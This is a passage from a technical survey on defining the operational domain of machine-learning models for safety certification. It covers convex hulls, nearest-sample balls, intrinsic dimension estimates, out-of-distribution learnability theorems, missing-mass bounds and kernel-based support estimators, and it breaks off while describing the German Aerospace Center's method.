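These numbers are sufficient, but they come from an upper bound and can be much larger than necessary. In the uniform case, Bonnet and colleagues' exact threshold has d in the exponent where Zhao and colleagues have d². The ranking of the three families is therefore less certain than the rapid growth with dimension. Heavy tails probably do reduce false exclusions, because a few very distant samples stretch the hull, but the stretched hull also encloses more empty space, which increases false inclusions.

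Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images. They first reduced each image to a central patch or a shrunken copy, and found that the share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell roughly exponentially as they kept more pixels. They then turned each image into 512 numbers, using either a random linear map or a network trained on ImageNet, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

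| Images and map | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random map | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| CIFAR, random map | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| ImageNet, random map | 81 | 48 | 22 |
| MNIST, trained network | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR, trained network | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet, trained network | 90 | 26 | 1 |

Using all the pixels, Yousefzadeh (2021) found in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* that every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the hull of its training set. For CIFAR-10, this was also true in the 64 features that a trained network computes just before it classifies an image. Using the hull as the domain would therefore exclude the entire CIFAR-10 test set, although Guérin and colleagues' network classifies most of it correctly. Including every test image would require a very loose tolerance, because the farthest one was about 3,500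 units from the hull, while two training images are on average 4,838 units apart.

The hull does better on small tables of numbers. Barbiero and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on 109 data sets with between 2 and 3,758 features. Random forests had an average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken labels, of 0.88 on test points inside the hull and 0.82 on those outside. The other two classifiers had similar gaps. Being inside the hull is some evidence that a prediction is reliable, though being outside is weak evidence that it isn't. For a handful of flight parameters the hull is a serious candidate, and engineers have measured its error rates on aviation data.

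### Counting cells

If no simple shape fits the domain, an engineer could describe it piece by piece. Suppose that inputs in the domain are always more than a distance τ from inputs outside it. The engineer can then divide the space into cells of diameter τ. No cell contains both kinds of input, so one known example is enough to classify its whole cell.

The number of cells needed to cover a region grows rapidly with dimension. A cube in d dimensions has a diagonal √d times its side, so a cubic cell of diameter τ has a side of τ/√d. A cubic region 10τ on a side therefore needs 10√d cells along each edge and (10√d)ᵈ in total. That is about 200 cells for d = 2, about 5,200 for d = 3 and 10¹⁵ for d = 10. Other cell shapes don't help much, because no set of diameter τ has more volume than a ball of that diameter. Even ideal cells would number at least 4 × 10¹² in ten dimensions. If a million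 samples were spread evenly over 10¹⁵ cells, a new sample would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of landing in a cell that already contained one.

This problem results from assuming nothing about the boundary except the gap τ. The condition x ≥ 0 avoids it because whoever wrote the condition already knew the shape of the domain.

### When near and far look alike

Another option is to accept an input if it lies within some radius of a training sample. This works only if inputs in the domain are noticeably closer to the samples than inputs outside it are, and in high dimension they may not be.

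Suppose each coordinate of each input is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The squared distance between two inputs is then a sum of d squared differences, which average 1/6 each. The sum grows in proportion to d, but its standard deviation grows only like √d, because large and small terms partly cancel. With 1,000 coordinates, the distance between two inputs is typically 12.9, give or take 0.24. With a million training samples, the nearest one to a new input will be roughly 11.8 away and the farthest roughly 14.0. (In two dimensions, the nearest would typically be about 0.0005 away.) But the point whose coordinates are all 0.5, which as an image would be a uniform grey, is only about 9.1 from a typical sample. A rule that accepts any input within 11 of a training sample would therefore accept the grey image and reject practically every genuine new input.

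This concentration of distances comes from having many *independent* coordinates. If all 1,000 coordinates were copies of one number, distances would vary as much as they do on a line. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly related, so distances between photographs vary more than they would if the pixels were independent. Among the CIFAR-10 training images, Yousefzadeh found that the closest pair was 701 units apart and the farthest 13,621 (0.14 and 2.8 times the average). If the pixels had been independent and uniform, all of the roughly 1.25 billion pairs would have been within about 7% of the average. These extremes don't show the typical spread, but they do show that the independent model is badly wrong for photographs.

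### How many dimensions images really have

The main reply to all these difficulties is that real data vary in far fewer ways than they have coordinates. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) gives the example of mobile phones. Their positions take three coordinates to record, but they lie on the Earth's surface, which is curved and two-dimensional. To interpolate between two phones, we should follow the surface, not a straight line through the ground. According to the manifold hypothesis, images likewise lie on or near a thin, curved set called a manifold, whose number of dimensions is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

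*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses this idea to reconcile the two sides, and concludes that most predictions are close to interpolation along the manifold but are extrapolation from the hull. That seems right, but it doesn't make the hull a suitable domain. The hull depends on the smallest flat space that contains the data, and a low-dimensional set can bend through many dimensions. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) uses the curve (sin t, sin 2t, …, sin 100t) as an example. A single number t fixes the position along the curve, yet a method that looks for flat spaces estimated its dimension as 98. Balestriero and colleagues sampled a different one-dimensional curve and found that the number of samples needed to keep new ones inside the hull still grew exponentially with the dimension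 of the flat space around it.

For definitions based on cells or distances, the intrinsic dimension matters more, so we would like to know it. Pope and colleagues estimated it from the distances between neighbours. If samples are spread evenly over an m-dimensional set, the number within a small distance r of a point grows like rᵐ, so the rate at which neighbours accumulate reveals m. With T_j for the distance from a point to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that point is

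m = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σ log(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹, summed over j = 1, …, k − 1.

"The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning" estimates the intrinsic dimension of image datasets using between 3 and 20 neighbours of each image. The estimates are 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 coordinates. The paper also checks the method on dog pictures from a generative model in which only ten input numbers can vary, and the estimate settles near 10.

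Other methods give very different answers. Stanczuk and colleagues use a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise from images. They add a little noise to an image many times, record the directions in which the model would move the noisy copies, and treat these as the directions that lead back to the manifold. The remaining directions run along the manifold, and their number is the intrinsic dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based estimates of 66 for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the neighbour-based figures as severe underestimates. Estimates also vary with image size. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports 97 for MNIST at 28 pixels on a side and 30 at 12. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension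 Estimators* (2025), eight estimators gave values from 7.9 to 84.7 for the same 6,742 pictures of the digit 1. An image collection may not even have a single intrinsic dimension, since Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that image collections fall into disconnected pieces of different dimensions.

All these estimates are well below the number of pixels, so they support the claim that images have relatively few degrees of freedom. They vary too much for an engineer to use them to determine how many samples a domain needs. Even the lowest is too high for a fine grid of cells. At the resolution used above, seven dimensions require about 9 billion cells, and MNIST has tens of thousands of images.

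### Blind spots of a feature map

In practice, an engineer can work with a few features instead of raw inputs. The engineer picks a map φ from inputs to features, chooses a set S of acceptable feature values, and defines the domain as all x for which φ(x) is in S. The features may come from a network's last layers, or they may be physical parameters such as altitude and speed. With only three features, even a grid of cells is feasible.

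But two inputs with the same features are then both included or both excluded, whatever S is. On the circle, we could replace each pair of numbers with its angle, which gives twelve evenly spaced values in one dimension. The standard Python function for this, atan2, returns 0 for the centre, (0, 0), as it does for the first sample, (1, 0). No choice of S can therefore exclude the centre without also excluding that sample. Physical parameters have the same weakness when they leave out something important, such as icing.

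Feature collapse occurs when a learned map sends different inputs to nearly the same features. Li and colleagues' network, which could barely distinguish dogs from cats, is an example. Some collapse is unavoidable, because no continuous map from 3,072 numbers to 64 can keep all inputs distinct. Training affects where collapse happens, and ordinary classification training penalises a network only for confusing the categories it was given.

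Estimates of the intrinsic dimension of a network's features are not a reliable guide to the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if every layer is Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most some fixed factor. Most common layers have this property. Yet the usual estimates rise over the early layers of many networks, so they cannot match the true dimension, even after correcting for a constant error.

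A Lipschitz map keeps nearby inputs close together, which protects against some false exclusions. Protecting against false inclusions requires the opposite bound, a constant ℓ > 0 such that inputs a distance τ apart always have features at least ℓτ apart. Schulte and Rügamer point out that most networks have no such guarantee. A map to fewer dimensions can't satisfy the bound for all inputs, though it might for the training data and the foreign inputs the engineer thought to include. A domain defined in feature space therefore depends on an assumption about which foreign inputs the system will receive, and that assumption can't be tested with data from familiar conditions.

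## What can be learned about a domain without assuming a distribution

A training set contains examples of what belongs to the domain but usually none of what lies outside it. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) study when a learner can still find the boundary. A learner cannot do so without some assumption about the outside inputs, and the papers' theorems show which assumptions are enough.

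### The learning problem

Suppose one distribution, the inside distribution, produces the inputs that belong to the domain, and another, the outside distribution, produces those that don't. The learner receives independent samples from the inside distribution only, and must return a rule that accepts or rejects every possible input. When the rule is in use, a fraction α of the inputs come from the outside distribution and the rest from the inside one. The rule's risk is its probability of a mistake:

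risk = (1 − α) × false exclusion rate + α × false inclusion rate.

If α is 0.1, a rule that rejects 5% of inside inputs and accepts 20% of outside ones has a risk of 0.045 + 0.02 = 0.065. Accepting everything has a risk of 0.1, and rejecting everything 0.9. Rejecting an inside input and accepting an outside one are mistakes in the source sense, because they depend on where the input came from and not on how well the model handles it.

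In this theory, we judge a learner by its worst result over a collection of cases, each pairing one inside distribution with one outside distribution. An assumption such as "the supports are disjoint" removes some cases. A learner succeeds in a case if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its risk is within ε of the lowest achievable, for whatever small ε and δ we choose. In uniform learning, we can name in advance a number of samples that is enough for every remaining case. In non-uniform learning, the learner still succeeds in every case and has a rule for when to stop sampling, but the number of samples it needs has no upper limit across cases, so an engineer can't know in advance how much data to collect.

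### Overlap and finite sets of inputs

For many kinds of classifier, a known number of labelled examples is enough for learning, whatever distribution they come from. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection has no such distribution-free guarantee. If any pair of inside and outside distributions is allowed, some pairs overlap, and the best decision in the overlap depends on α, the fraction of test inputs that come from outside. When the two distributions are identical, for example, the best rule accepts everything if α is below one half and rejects everything if it is above. The learner trains only on inside samples, which give no information about α, so it can't tell which rule to use.

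Fang and colleagues then consider only cases with disjoint supports. Learning still fails if the candidate rules have a finite VC dimension, each input is rejected by at least one rule, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning, and neural networks generally have one. Judging detectors by AUROC leads to similar impossibility results, so the problem isn't just where to put a threshold.

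For fully connected networks, a large enough architecture can learn all the disjoint cases if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but this helps little in practice because 3,072 pixel values with 256 levels each allow about 10^7,398 different images. Learning can also succeed if there are only finitely many inside distributions. For bounded inputs, this requires each inside distribution to have a single rule that comes close to the lowest achievable rate of both errors, whatever the outside distribution. A third positive result assumes upper and lower limits on the density of an equal mixture of inside and outside inputs. The upper limit prevents the outside distribution from concentrating in a tiny region that the learner would overlook.

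### Disjoint supports are not enough

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that allowing more complex rules or unlimited samples does not solve the problem of disjoint supports. Suppose the inside distribution is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the learner draws 1,000 samples. Now suppose the interval has a gap one-millionth wide, and the entire outside distribution is on a single point y inside the gap. The supports are disjoint, but the chance that any of the original samples fell in the gap is at most 0.001. The learner therefore almost always receives the same data as it would without the gap, and returns the same rule. If that rule accepts y, it accepts every outside input. Since the gap could be anywhere, avoiding this mistake means rejecting the whole interval, and then the rule also rejects every inside input. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the gap could be narrower.

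To turn this into a bound, suppose the learner's expected risk is at most λ in every case. When there is a gap, false inclusions contribute α times the probability that the rule accepts y, so this probability can be at most about λ/α. The rule therefore accepts, on average, at most a share λ/α of the interval. When there is no gap, it must then reject at least 1 − λ/α of the inside inputs, which gives

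λ ≥ (1 − α)(1 − λ/α), and hence λ ≥ α(1 − α).

For α = 0.1 the bound is 0.09, only slightly below the risk of 0.1 that comes from accepting everything. The argument ignores false exclusions when there is a gap. The rule makes nearly as many of these as it does without a gap, so counting them gives a stronger bound. If the rule accepts an average share v of the interval, its risk averaged over the positions of the gap is about αv + (1 − α)(1 − v), which is at least the smaller of α and 1 − α. So in the worst case, no learner does appreciably better than the better of two trivial rules, accepting everything and rejecting everything.

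The same example refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that learning succeeds whenever the candidate rules are learnable in ordinary classification and, in each case, one of them comes close to the lowest rate of both errors. The candidates here are all the rules that accept the whole interval except one point. Their VC dimension is 1, because no rule rejects two points. In each case with a gap, the rule that leaves out y makes no mistakes, but the learner can't tell from inside samples where y is. In ordinary classification the learner would also receive labelled outside inputs, and the first of them would be y.

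Garov and Chaudhuri also extend the "no free lunch" theorem of ordinary learning theory, which says that no learner works for every problem with a fixed number of samples. Suppose that 2,000 of 3,000 distinct inputs are inside and the rest are outside, with every such split equally likely. A learner with 1,000 samples has seen at most half of the inside inputs and has no reason to treat one unseen input differently from another. If it rejects all the unseen inputs, its risk is at least (1 − α)/2. If it accepts them all, its risk is α. The expected risk is therefore at least the smaller of the two. The same argument works for any number of samples, as long as the collection includes a set of inputs three times as large as the sample that can be divided between inside and outside in every possible way, with the probability spread freely within each part.

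This obstacle remains even when inside and outside inputs are far apart. We could place the inputs at intervals of 2τ along a line, so that the separation is greater than τ in every case, and an unlimited line has room for as many inputs as the argument requires.

### Accepting only what every possible case allows

A learner can always avoid false inclusions by being cautious enough. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure checks an input against every case in the collection that could have produced the learner's samples. It accepts the input only if the input lies outside the support of the outside distribution in all of these cases. The true case is one of them, so the false inclusion rate is zero. However, this caution can cause false exclusions. If the supports are known only to be disjoint, any point other than the samples could be an outside input, so the rule accepts only the samples.

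The cautious rule becomes useful when the supports are known to be more than some separation distance τ apart. No outside input then lies within τ of any sample, so the rule can accept the whole ball of radius τ around each sample. Without further assumptions, it can't accept anything else, because the outside distribution could be concentrated entirely at any point farther than τ from every sample.

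On the circle of compass headings, τ = 0.3 gives a domain that excludes the centre and includes every heading, because each heading is within about 0.26 of a sample. The domain also includes the point (1.2, 0), which is 0.2 from the first sample. If (1.2, 0) is an outside input, the assumption that τ = 0.3 was false. With τ = 0.19 the balls exclude that point but leave gaps between the twelve samples, and covering the whole circle requires at least 17 evenly spaced samples.

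A limit on how sharply a density can change can replace τ. A density p is Hölder continuous if |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ, and the learner has to know C and γ. If the outside density obeys this limit, it can rise only gradually around each inside sample, where it is zero. In one dimension with C = γ = 1, an interval that extends 0.1 on each side of a sample contains at most 0.01 of the outside probability. Small regions around the samples therefore admit few outside inputs, but they no longer exclude them all. If the inside density obeys the limit instead, it must be low near any outside input, so the learner accepts only cells that contain many samples. This second method is a density threshold, so it depends on an assumption about the distribution.

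If the inside support is assumed to be convex, it contains every weighted average of the samples, so the learner can safely accept their convex hull. In one dimension, the hull is the interval from the smallest sample to the largest. A new inside input falls outside this interval only if it is the smallest or largest of all N + 1 inputs, which has a probability of at most 2/(N + 1). With 199 samples, the expected false exclusion rate is at most 1%.

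In two dimensions, the hull can miss almost all of the inside probability, however many samples we take. Suppose the domain is a disc, with 99% of the inside probability spread evenly around its edge and 1% over its interior. The hull of any finite number of samples is a polygon that touches the edge only at the samples, so it contains at most 1% of the inside probability. A version of the gap argument shows that no other learner can handle all the convex cases either. If the inside distribution must have a density, it can't put any probability on the edge, and the hull succeeds with enough samples. But a density can concentrate 99% of the probability in an arbitrarily thin ring next to the edge, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every case.

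The table summarises these results. "No" means that no learner can handle every case that satisfies the assumption, although some learner might handle a smaller collection of those cases.

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known τ apart | Yes, with balls of radius τ | Only if the inside support has a known maximum diameter |
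| Disjoint supports; inside or outside density Hölder continuous with known constants | Yes, with small regions around samples, or cells that contain many samples | Only if the inside support has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports; convex inside support | Only in one dimension | Only in one dimension |
| Disjoint supports; convex inside support; inside distribution has a density | Yes, with the convex hull | No in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum diameter |

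### How many samples a known separation requires

When τ is known and the domain is bounded, we can calculate how many samples are enough. We divide the domain into K cells of diameter at most τ. If a cell contains a sample, the ball around that sample covers the whole cell. The false exclusion rate is therefore at most the probability that a new inside input lands in a cell with no sample, which is called the unseen mass.

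Berend and Kontorovich (2011), in *The Missing Mass Problem*, derive a bound on this quantity. If cell i has probability pᵢ, all N samples miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ, so the expected unseen mass is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ.

A very rare cell contributes little to this sum because it has little probability, and a common one contributes little because the samples are unlikely to miss it. Each term is largest when pᵢ = 1/(N + 1), and even then it is less than 1/(eN), where e ≈ 2.718. Adding up K terms gives

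expected unseen mass ≤ K/(eN).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the probabilities of the cells, so the bound is distribution-free. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 37 samples per cell. A square region 10τ on a side has about 200 cells and needs about 7,400 samples. A ten-dimensional cube with the same side length has about 10¹⁵ cells and needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ samples. Only cells with positive probability under the inside distribution count towards K, so data on a thin set needs fewer samples, though the number is still impractical for images.

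The bound is nearly exact for some distributions. With 200 cells and 7,400 samples, one such distribution gives 199 cells a probability of 1/7,401 each and the last cell the rest. The 199 rare cells hold 2.7% of the probability, and the samples miss 37% of them on average, which leaves an unseen mass of 0.99%. If all 200 cells were equally likely, about 920 samples would be enough to reduce the average unseen mass to 1%. Not knowing the distribution therefore multiplies the amount of data needed by about eight, which is small compared with the effect of dimension.

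This calculation bounds the average false exclusion rate over possible training sets. Garov and Chaudhuri instead require the rate to stay below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove this by taking enough samples to reach, with that probability, every cell whose own probability is at least ε/K, where K is the number of cells. This takes about (K/ε) ln(K/δ) samples, or about 198,000 for 200 cells and ε = δ = 0.01.

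If the number of cells is infinite, the expected unseen mass still falls to zero, but it can fall arbitrarily slowly. Berend and Kontorovich show that, for any decreasing sequence that starts below 1 and tends to zero, some distribution keeps the expected unseen mass above the corresponding term at every sample size. Uniform learning therefore needs a bounded domain as well as a known τ.

### Estimating false exclusions from the samples

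An engineer who can't count the cells can directly estimate the false exclusion rate, which is the probability that a new inside input will lie farther than r from every sample. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022) estimates it by the share of samples that have no other sample within distance r. With N samples, the root-mean-square error is at most √(7/N), or one percentage point for 70,000 samples, whatever the distribution or dimension. The method generalises one that Alan Turing's team found while breaking the Enigma cipher. Their method estimates the probability that the next word will be new by the share of words that have appeared exactly once.

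The estimate requires independent samples, and it fails on the circle because we placed the twelve samples at even intervals instead of drawing them at random. Neighbouring samples are 0.52 apart, so with r = 0.3 every sample is isolated and the estimated false exclusion rate is 100%, even though the balls cover the whole circle.

Maurer also gives an upper limit on the false exclusion rate, which is often more useful for safety. The engineer goes through the samples in order and finds the share of the last 10,000 that lay farther than r from every earlier sample. The probability that the true rate exceeds twice this share plus 0.002 is below 0.1%. If none of the last 10,000 samples lay that far from all earlier ones, the engineer can be highly confident that the rate is below 0.2%.

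Both methods concern the samples the engineer already has. Maurer proves that no estimator can reliably predict, for every distribution, the average false exclusion rate over fresh training sets of the same size. Suppose that in a space of very high dimension most of the probability lies on a sphere of radius 1, with a little at its centre. Balls of radius 1.2 around samples on the sphere cover almost none of it, because random points on such a sphere are about 1.41 apart. A ball of the same radius around the centre covers the whole sphere. The false exclusion rate is therefore zero if at least one sample lands at the centre, and almost 100% otherwise.

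### Where the separation distance could come from

Samples from inside the domain can help estimate false exclusions, but the guarantee against false inclusions depends entirely on τ, and inside samples contain no information about τ. The training data would be the same whether the outside distribution were at a distance of 1 from the domain or 0.01. We can use the distances between training samples to judge how thoroughly we have sampled the domain, but not how far away the nearest outside input is.

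Collecting outside inputs gives only an upper limit on τ, since the next one might be closer, but a safe radius needs a lower limit. Garov and Chaudhuri say that a gap generally appears when inside and outside data have different labels or styles, or when a suitably trained network represents them. This makes it plausible to assume a gap for many benchmarks, but it does not give a lower limit that holds for uncollected inputs.

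Engineers can sometimes get a lower limit from what they know about the equipment. If the compass sensor either works and reports an arrow of length 1, or fails and reports (0, 0), any τ below 1 is justified. The list of failures has to be complete, though, because a sensor that jams at (1, 0) produces inputs with no separation from the domain.

The claim that the domain is meant to support can also determine how far the domain extends from each sample. Suppose the claim is that a model's error is at most 3 degrees, and the error at every sample is at most 1 degree. Suppose also that neither the model's output nor the correct answer changes by more than 5 degrees per unit of distance. Moving a distance r from a sample then adds at most 10r degrees to the error, so the claim holds within 0.2 units of every sample. Here "outside" means that the error is too large, which is the performance sense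 of OOD. An engineer may be able to compute a limit on how fast the network's output changes, but the limit for the correct answer is an assumption about the task.

### Labels, attacks and a wrong separation distance

The risk in these theorems does not depend on what the model does with the inputs it accepts. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, when the supports are disjoint, we can learn a membership test and a classifier separately and then combine them. When the supports overlap, the combination can do worse than rejecting every input. Suppose 40% of inputs are outside the domain, the inside inputs have two equally common labels, and all three groups have the same uniform distribution. The best membership test accepts everything, because most inputs are inside. The classifier then mislabels half of the inside inputs, so the total risk is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, compared with 0.6 for rejecting everything.

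The theorems also assume that every outside input meets the separation distance, but an attacker has no reason to choose inputs that do. If someone changes a training image by less than τ, the union of balls accepts the result, even if the change makes the model fail. We could classify the altered image as an outside input, but the supports would then be less than τ apart and the guarantee would no longer apply. For systems that aren't under attack, the worst-case results may be too pessimistic, because nobody chooses the distributions to defeat the learner. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest studying average cases, or letting the learner use a batch of unlabelled inputs collected during operation, but they leave both ideas to future work.

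If τ is too small, the union of balls still excludes every outside input but needs more samples. In ten dimensions, halving τ multiplies the number of cells by 1,024. Setting τ too large is worse because the balls can then include outside inputs, and an engineer can't detect this from the training data. Maurer's estimate of false exclusions can only fall as the radius grows, so an engineer who relied on it alone would always prefer a larger radius.

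## Domains built as sets around the data

An engineer who doesn't know the separation distance can still build a domain from regions around the training samples, but needs another way to choose the regions' size. The simplest such domain is a union of balls around the samples, which Devroye and Wise proposed in 1980 for detecting abnormal behaviour. Statisticians call it the Devroye–Wise estimator. Later methods replace the balls with smoother shapes, and a calibration step can set their size from the rate of false exclusions the engineer will accept.

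### Running the test on the circle

Given a radius r, the membership test has three steps:

1. Compute the distance from the new input to each training sample.
2. Find the smallest of these distances.
3. Accept the input if the smallest distance is at most r.

The program stores the samples but never constructs the region itself, so it runs in any number of dimensions. With the twelve samples on the circle of headings, it gives these results:

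| Input | Smallest distance | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, (0, 0) | 1 | reject | reject | accept |
| Point on the circle at 15° | 0.261 | reject | accept | accept |
| (1.2, 0) | 0.2 | accept | accept | accept |

At r = 0.2, the balls leave gaps between the samples, so the test wrongly rejects the point at 15°, along with about 23% of all genuine headings. It also accepts (1.2, 0), which is a false inclusion because a working sensor always reports an arrow of length 1.

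At r = 0.3, the balls still cover the whole circle, and the accepted region is a bumpy ring. The ring contains arrows between 0.7 and 1.3 units long in the direction of a sample, but only those between 0.81 and 1.12 halfway between two samples. The test therefore accepts an arrow of length 1.2 that points due east but rejects one of the same length that points 15° north of east, although the sensor fault is the same.

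At r = 1.0, the balls meet at the centre, so the test accepts an arrow with no direction. It also accepts every arrow up to 1.93 units long.

Any radius from 0.262 to just under 1 classifies both the headings and the centre correctly. None of these radii excludes (1.2, 0), because that point is closer to a sample than the genuine heading at 15° is. Fixing this would take more samples or a different metric.

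### How quickly the balls approach the support

Suppose the samples are independent draws from a distribution with bounded support S. Statisticians usually measure the error of the union of balls by its Hausdorff distance from S, which is the smallest ε such that every point of each set is within ε of the other. Every sample lies in S, so no accepted input is more than r from S. If the balls also cover S, the Hausdorff distance is at most r. The error therefore depends on how small r can be while the balls still cover S.

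This requires a condition on the distribution that Cholaquidis, Moreno and Pateiro-López (2023), in *On standardness*, examine in detail. A distribution is standard if, for some δ > 0, every small enough ball centred in S has a probability of at least δ times its volume. In d dimensions, a ball of radius ε has volume ω_d εᵈ, where ω_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1, so its probability is at least δω_d εᵈ. All n samples miss it with probability at most exp(−nδω_d εᵈ). Covering S takes a number of such balls proportional to ε⁻ᵈ, so the probability that the samples miss any of them is at most a constant times

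ε⁻ᵈ exp(−nδω_d εᵈ).

This tends to zero as n grows if we set

ε = [2 log n / (nδω_d)]^(1/d).

Every point of S is then within 2ε of a sample. *On Poincaré cone property* (2014) gives a bound without the factor of 2, so Cholaquidis and colleagues recommend a radius larger than this ε. The error of the union of balls therefore shrinks like (log n/n)^(1/d).

For samples spread evenly over a unit square, δ is 1/4, because a small ball centred on a corner has a quarter of its area inside the square. The recommended radius is 0.13 for 1,000 samples and 0.017 for 100,000. In a ten-dimensional unit cube, only 1/1,024 of a small ball centred on a corner lies inside the cube, and the recommended radius is still 0.64 for a million samples. If the data lie on a thin set, so that small balls have a probability of at least aε^b for some b below d, the same counting argument gives an error that shrinks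 like (log n/n)^(1/b). For data on a curve, b is 1 regardless of the number of coordinates.

Standardness restricts both the shape of the support and how probability is spread over it. It fails for points drawn uniformly from the region between the horizontal axis and the curve y = x², for x from 0 to 1. This region narrows to a sharp point at the origin, so a ball of radius ε centered there overlaps the region in an area of only about ε³/3. As a fraction of the ball's area, this overlap shrinks to zero with ε.

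Cholaquidis and colleagues prove that no procedure can consistently determine from samples whether a distribution is standard, so an engineer has to assume that it is. For a standard distribution, the largest valid δ can be estimated under slightly stronger conditions, but the obvious estimator is inaccurate. It calculates the share of samples that fall in a ball around each sample, then divides the lowest share by the ball's volume. On data from a four-dimensional ball of volume 1, where the true δ is 0.5, this estimator averaged 0.30 with 9,000 samples, and a corrected version averaged 0.47. Using 0.30 instead of 0.5 would make the recommended radius about 13% too large.

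Hausdorff distance is also a poor guide to how often a membership test makes mistakes. *Optimal rates of convergence for persistence diagrams in Topological Data Analysis* (2013) notes that, by this measure, the union of balls is no better an estimate than the samples alone. Yet a test that accepted only the samples would reject practically every new input from a distribution with a density. The volume that the test wrongly includes or excludes is more informative. In *Asymptotic Normality in Density Support Estimation*, Biau, Cadre and colleagues prove that this volume is approximately normally distributed for the union of balls when there are many samples, under mild assumptions about the density and the radii. But volume doesn't measure how often the system will receive inputs from the misclassified regions.

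### Smoother boundaries

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around unlabelled samples. Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999), in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, aim to find a "simple" set that a new draw from the distribution falls outside with a chosen probability, such as 5%. The test accepts x if

f(x) = Σ wᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − b

is positive, where k is a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The weights wᵢ may be zero for most of the training samples, so the program can discard those samples. A penalty on large weights keeps the boundary simple.

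*Data Domain Description using Support Vectors* (Tax and Duin, 1999) describes a closely related method that finds the smallest sphere around the data. For the twelve headings, this is the disc of radius 1, which excludes (1.2, 0) but includes the centre. Replacing ordinary distances with kernels allows more complicated boundaries. With a Gaussian kernel and matching settings, the method gives the same test as the one-class support vector machine.

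These methods assume a kernel, a kernel width and some idea of where anomalies occur, although they don't require a formula for the distribution. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) assume that anomalies are "not concentrated" and show that this leads to a density threshold. The dependence on coordinates that Le Lan and Dinh identified therefore affects this approach too.

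Another method uses the Christoffel function, which Vu, Bachoc and Pauwels (2020), in *Rate of convergence for geometric inference based on the empirical Christoffel function*, study as a way to estimate a support. To score an input z, we consider all polynomials P up to a chosen degree that equal 1 at z, and find the smallest possible average of P² over the samples:

Λ(z) = min (1/N) Σ P(xᵢ)², subject to P(z) = 1.

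If some polynomial equals 1 at z and is nearly zero at every sample, then Λ(z) is small and the polynomial separates z from the data. The test accepts z if Λ(z) is at or above a threshold. Λ(z) has an exact formula that uses the inverse of a matrix of averages over the samples, so computing it doesn't require a search over polynomials.

On the circle, the result depends heavily on the degree. With degree 1, the score at distance ρ from the origin is 1/(1 + 2ρ²). This is highest at the centre, so any threshold that accepts the headings also accepts the centre. With degree 2, the polynomial 1 − x² − y² equals 1 at the centre and 0 at every sample, so the centre scores zero. Rescaling this polynomial shows that every other point off the circle, including (1.2, 0), also scores zero, while every point on the circle scores 1/5. Any threshold between 0 and 1/5 therefore accepts exactly the genuine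 headings, which no union of balls around the twelve samples can do. This works so well because the circle happens to be the solution set of a degree-2 equation. Like the support itself, the test is too strict in practice, because it rejects headings with rounded coordinates.

Vu and colleagues' theorems require a bounded support with an interior, so they don't cover data on a curve. They also assume that a ball of some fixed radius can roll along both sides of the boundary, which rules out corners, and that the density doesn't fall too quickly near the boundary. If the density decreases there like the r-th power of the distance to the boundary, the error shrinks at a rate arbitrarily close to n^(−1/(d + 2r + 2)), which Vu and colleagues acknowledge is not the best possible. The number of polynomial terms is a more practical difficulty. For the 350 numbers in the helicopter's input window,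 degree 2 requires 61,776 terms and degree 4 about 643 million, and in practice there must be more samples than terms.

Estimating the density and accepting inputs where it is positive also suffers from the problem of dimension. *Adaptation to Lowest Density Regions with Application to Support Recovery* (Patschkowski and Rohde, 2016) shows that with n samples in d dimensions, the volume of the errors can shrink no faster than about n^(−γβ/(β + d)), where β measures the smoothness of the density and γ measures how little of the support has very low density. With β = γ = 1 and ten dimensions, the exponent is −1/11.

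### The German Aerospace Center's kernel-based domain

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, designed their domain for certifying aircraft systems. Christensen and colleagues call the training samples anchors and give each one a bell-shaped local affinity,

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ),

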